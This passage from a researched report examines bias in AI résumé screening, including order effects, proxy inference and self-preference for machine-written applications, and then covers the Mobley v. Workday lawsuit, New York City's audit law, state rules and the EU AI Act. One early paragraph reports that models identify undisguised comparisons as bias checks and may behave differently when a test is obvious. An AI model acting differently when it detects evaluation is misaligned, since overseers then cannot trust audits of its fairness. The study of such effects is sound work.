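The findings conflict partly because researchers put the question differently. Chen and Xiao (*Beyond the Name*, 2026) made nine models choose between nearly identical résumés and got a selection ratio of 0.39 for minority candidates against Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, most models called at least 94% of the pairs equal and the gap disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties but still found an advantage for the first candidate on a list,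 about as large as any effect of race or sex they measured.

Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. When asked the purpose of an earlier request, the models in that study described 89% of the undisguised comparisons as checks for bias, but only 2% of those hidden among résumés of varying quality. The hidden comparisons also showed no gap in hiring, which makes the result more convincing. But the study used only 12 invented résumés for each field and very short prompts, without the company details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

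A model can also treat groups unequally when the average gap between them is zero. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study by the freelance marketplace Malt, found that a language model discriminated little on average but weighted skills and experience differently depending on the candidate's group.

### Clues that remain without a name

Removing names from résumés doesn't remove proxies for ethnicity and sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering to 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and tested 18 models on them. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, and sex mainly from hobbies and activities.

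Résumés with clues suggesting Chinese or white men generally ranked highest, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women were among the lowest. In one-to-one comparisons with a résumé that had no such clues, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points. In name tests, by contrast, recent models favour minority and female names if they favour anyone. Some clues may have looked relevant to the job, since a robotics club, unlike baking, suggests technical interest. But that can't fully explain the ranking, because the Chinese version won most often in all four models that the researchers tested with résumés differing only in stated language.

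Chen and Xiao found a much smaller effect in Australia. The models they tested correctly identified a candidate's background 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests, yet minority and Anglo candidates' scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for a gap. Tiny differences can still matter when an employer interviews only the top scorers. For example, if 40 applicants score 92 and one scores 91.9, a cut-off of 92 rejects only that one.

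Speech patterns may be another clue, but the evidence comes from older models. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Filters* that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, gave lower scores to anonymous interview transcripts from India than to those from the UK. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while many of the British participants were older, so experience could explain some of the difference.

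### Preference for machine-written applications

Many applicants now write their applications with the same kinds of model that employers use to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. The models then chose between the original and rewritten versions.

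After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, GPT-4o would choose its own version over the human one about 91% of the time, a preference of 82 percentage points. The larger models' preferences ranged from 67 to 82 points. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut its preference to 61 points, and adding the votes of two small models cut it to 30. In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview. The models are from 2024, and they saw only the summaries.

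*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models and fuller applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators were given only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured model, gained 0.45 points on average, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, the least favoured, lost 0.53. When the evaluators were also given the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on the CV alone.

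Small gains still moved some people across the cut-off. In the worst combination, where 25 strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and 25 moderate ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more strong candidates lost their places than when everyone used the same model. Evaluators rewarded letters most when their content closely matched the job advertisement.

The two models that fared worst were small ones that run on an applicant's laptop. Pagan and colleagues argue that this hurts people who can't pay for better tools, although free versions of commercial chatbots weaken that argument. They tested no letters written by people, so their figures don't measure how much someone loses by writing without AI.

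### Which faults disappear, stay or arrive

If a client gives a general language model none of its past decisions, the model can't learn the prejudices of the client's recruiters and supervisors from labels. It also isn't limited to learning from the people the client hired. Fine-tuning the model on the client's records brings back both problems, and including examples in the prompt does so to some extent.

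Proxies remain a problem with language models, which can infer a person's background from ordinary text. The scores are also still hard to check, because the client won't know how rejected applicants would have performed. None of these studies compared a language model's scores with later job performance, so a client has even less evidence that the scores are valid than it would for a model fitted to supervisors' ratings.

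With language models, many employers can still reject the same candidate, and this could happen even when they use different vendors. In the study by Bone and colleagues, post-training raised from 5.6% to 17.3% the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject. If each model had rejected half the candidates at random, the share would have been about 1%. Much of the agreement was about qualifications, which an employer might welcome, but the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

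Language models introduce a preference for certain models' writing and an advantage for applicants who come first in a list. A model that scores each applicant separately can't have the second bias. The client also depends on tuning that the language model's developer can change. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points in 2023, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither in 2026. A client that tested one of these models would have to test again before switching to the next.

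## Who is answerable when a tool discriminates?

US law holds employers responsible for discrimination in how they select staff, even when they buy the screening from a vendor. Whether the vendor is also responsible is less settled. The main test is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco that has produced several rulings since 2023 but no finding that any tool discriminates.

### An applicant sues the vendor

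In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers who had turned him down. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every application failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he said, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. The insurer Unum rejected another at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, from which a tool could infer his race, sex and approximate age.

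Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley file a fuller one. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed the central claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation of the law, so the order contains no findings about how Workday's software works.

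The order counts the long run of rejections as evidence, but it may be weaker evidence than it sounds. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. If every application had that 7.6% chance of an offer, only about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But competitive jobs are much harder to get. The company in *Hiring as Exploration* received about 200 applications per opening, and with a 1-in-200 chance each time, about 61% of people who applied 100 times would get no offers. The 1:50 a.m. email is better evidence that software made the decision, although the software could have been applying a fixed rule set by the employer.

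### When a vendor counts as the employer's agent

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent if its clients have handed it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin drew on older cases about outside companies, including one against a benefits administrator whose mortality tables led to higher pensions for men. In Lin's view, an agent can be liable whether it does the work with people or with software.

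Under the order, the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an employer's agent if the employer uses it to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin gave a practical reason for holding vendors liable. If a vendor built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and hid this from its clients, the clients would have no intent to discriminate. Unless the vendor were liable, nobody would be answerable for the intentional discrimination.

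Two of Mobley's other arguments failed, leaving only his claim of disparate impact. Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and did not plausibly allege that Workday found candidates for employers. He also hadn't shown that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

Under this reasoning, a vendor is more exposed when its model chooses the criteria than when it applies the client's. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) concludes that employers need to be able to explain which features they switched on and why. A custom assessment falls between these cases, because the client chooses the high performers and the vendor's software finds the weights. The rulings so far don't settle how to divide responsibility if the bias came from the client's own ratings.

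*Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, and that the agency relied partly on guidance it later deleted. Some lawyers expect the deletion to weaken the agent theory. Chang (2026), in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, argues that it won't, because the theory is based on the Restatement, a standard summary of American common law. The 2024 order supports that view, since Lin relied on the wording of the statutes and on earlier court decisions.

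### What did Workday's tools learn from?

In a passage of his complaint about a connector that links Workday to pymetrics' games, Mobley alleges that Workday's algorithms learn only from a company's incumbents and so help it "build a homogenous workforce". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes the passage. Mobley also alleges that the connector can detect that a client disfavours a protected group and then recommend fewer members of that group. In September 2026 the plaintiffs alleged more broadly that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that customers control how applicants are sorted and rejected.

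The answer may differ from tool to tool:

| Tool | What it does, by Workday's account | Public evidence about its training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares skills in a job posting with skills in an application, and reports a match from "strong" to "low" | No evidence in the court's orders that it learns from past hires |
| Spotlight, from HiredScore | Measures how well an application fits the opening | A Workday datasheet mentions balanced positive and negative examples, but not whose decisions they record |
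| Fetch, from HiredScore | Finds past applicants who might suit an opening | The same datasheet covers HiredScore in general |
| Assessment Connector | Links employers to other companies' assessments | pymetrics trained its models on clients' high performers and on players from its own database |

The allegation fits pymetrics best, although "only" is too strong even there, because pymetrics' negative examples came from outside the client. But Workday's lawyers told the court, without offering evidence, that the connector merely links to other companies' AI. When Workday opposed class certification in November 2026, it named the other three tools in its brief as the ones in dispute. Pymetrics, the product with the best-documented link to incumbents, may therefore play little part in the next stage of the case.

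Workday also says that two companies built those three tools and trained them on different data. That could be true even if some of the data recorded employers' past choices. No judge has yet decided what data any of the tools were trained on.

The plaintiffs could win without proving where the bias came from. For disparate impact, they have to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. In 2024, the claims about training data and the complaint's references to Amazon's abandoned résumé tool helped make causation plausible. Later, statistics about applicants' scores could help establish causation instead. A tool that learned nothing from past hires could also have a disparate impact, for instance if it failed to recognize older names for current skills.

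### From one applicant to millions

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which others can join by opting in. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically. A "low" skills match could count. Applicants whom the software screened out purely on the employer's own criteria would not qualify.

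Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. Lin replied that the size of an alleged wrong is no reason to keep people from hearing about it. The test at this stage is lenient, and passing it directly leads only to the court sending out notices.

Workday also argued that the connector's effect would depend on each client's existing workforce, so there was no single policy to judge. Lin ruled that such differences don't prevent a collective claim if statistics can show the net effect of a common system. But a large group that has to prove an overall effect could lose because of the pooled figure, even if some clients' models were badly skewed. In pymetrics' records, for example, the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, although 82 positions had adverse impact on them.

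In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three named plaintiffs, a sex discrimination claim and claims under California's employment law. On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed the California claims to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, point out that a vendor may therefore face claims under California law from applicants who live and apply elsewhere. Under that law, Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable.

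The same ruling let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that hiring tools can treat gaps for medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as proxies for illness. Without ruling on the merits, Lin rejected a new claim on behalf of an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add either.

The age claim has a weakness that the race and sex claims don't. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, so a higher court may not consider it until much later.

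The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, 2026, eight months after a deadline that the court had already extended once. They had told the court that late or incomplete documents from Workday had delayed nearly all their depositions, according to a January order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that:

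- there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people;
- recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the question job by job;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data had no ages in it, and gave no opinion on causation;
- the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

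If those counts are right, fewer than one in five of the employers used any of the disputed features, which seriously weakens the assumption that applying through Workday meant being scored by it. The comparison between the two sets of employers is less persuasive, because nearly all employers reject nearly all applicants. A tool that halved an applicant's chance of an offer from 4% to 2% would raise the rejection rate only from 96% to 98%, a difference too small to detect from a few people's accounts.

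Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The hearing is about whether applicants can sue as a group, so even a complete win for Workday wouldn't show that its tools are fair.

### Evidence that a lawsuit may not reach

Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can usually demand documents from the other side, which might show what a model learned, but attorney-client privilege protects some of them. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data private under this privilege because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler ruled that this did not waive the privilege.

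Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to obtain that data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the ruling depended almost entirely on contract terms about who owns the data and where it is stored. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools.

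In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but if vendors follow it, the public will see fewer results. It would also hide the labels and any separate measure of how well people worked, which outsiders most need to detect label bias.

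### Federal law with little federal enforcement

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, so a president can't repeal it. Federal enforcement, however, has changed since 2025. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website that January, and in April Executive Order 14281 made disparate impact cases a low priority for federal agencies, as Chang recounts. The EEOC later told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions the argument, made in a June 2026 federal memo, that such enforcement contradicts Title VII itself. Courts don't have to accept that view, and applicants can still sue, though they have to find lawyers and data without help from an agency that has the power to investigate.

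The EEOC's plan to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines also affects how employers deal with biased labels. The Guidelines remain in force until a final rule takes effect. They warn that supervisors' evaluations may be biased, and they tell employers who validate a test to check their performance measures for anything that would unfairly change one group's scores. They also ask larger employers to track whether the selection process for each job has adverse impact.

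In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests with a study that compared employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The study also covered only experienced white workers, whereas the mill used the tests on applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not white. A plaintiff could raise both objections against a model trained on ratings of current employees. The Court relied partly on the EEOC's guidelines of the time, so employers may argue that the decision carries less weight once the agency has no such guidelines.

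A court examines labels this closely only after a plaintiff shows a disparity, so an employer may never have to defend the ratings if its vendor has equalized the pass rates.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias testing even if no one has complained. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

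The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require testing for age or disability, and it sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

The definition also leaves out many tools. A score counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore conclude that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and publish no audit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that employer broke the law or the law didn't apply.

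Enforcement has been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement, during which it received two complaints. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but auditors examining the same companies found at least 17 potential violations.

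Even a perfectly enforced audit would reveal little about the labels used to train a model. In the earlier example, where supervisors underrated group B, an auditor would report the impact ratio of 0.64 but couldn't tell whether the ratings were fair. If the vendor had adjusted the model until both groups passed equally often, the ratio would be 1.00 whatever was wrong with the ratings. Candidates can ask an employer what type of data the tool collects and where it comes from, but the law doesn't require the employer to say what outcome the model predicts.

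### State rules

Four states have passed rules that take different approaches:

| State | Starts | Main duties for hiring | What it could reveal about labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 1, 2025 | Keep data from automated decision systems for four years | The records used to customize a model, if a plaintiff can obtain them |
| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | Tell applicants about AI, and avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | Nothing directly |
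| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | No use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim | Nothing directly |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | Possibly the kinds of data used in training |

California's employment rules come closest to addressing the problem. The data employers must keep include any used to develop or customize a tool for a particular employer. For a custom assessment, that should include the ratings used to train it. The rules don't require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer tested, how well it tested and how it responded to the results. That gives employers a reason to test and to disclose the tests, which conflicts with the advice to keep them privileged. Starting January 1, 2027, separate privacy rules will require notices and access to information about some automated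 decisions.

The Illinois law bans employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. This may prevent the crudest abuses, but many other features carry the same information. An applicant who receives a notice learns that an employer used AI, but may not know that the AI copied past recruiters' choices.

Mills calls Connecticut's provision the strictest state provision on employer liability. It may change less in practice than that suggests, because employers in other states can't excuse discrimination by blaming software either.

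Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious. It would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to assess their tools every year. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect, with a narrower law that drops both duties. An annual assessment might have forced an employer to write down why it trusted its ratings. An explanation to one rejected applicant is much less likely than an assessment to expose an error that affects a whole group.

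### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment.

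The act goes further into training data than any of the US rules. Vendors will have to:

- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure;
- check for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs shape its future inputs;
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors;
- describe in their technical documentation where the data came from and how they were labelled.

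A vendor that trains on supervisors' ratings would have to state that it treats those ratings as a measure of performance, and look for reasons to doubt that assumption. The second duty also covers the feedback loops described earlier. Employers will have to tell applicants and workers' representatives that they use such a system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The public will see little of this. Vendors of hiring tools can generally certify their own compliance, and the detailed documentation goes to regulators who ask for it. A regulator who reads it will know which labels the vendor used but may be unable to tell whether those labels were fair. Judging fairness takes separate evidence, such as anonymously graded work samples, which the act does not specifically require vendors to collect.

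The act's high-risk duties also don't apply to a system already on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells a model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore keep supplying it to private employers for years without documenting the labels used to train it.
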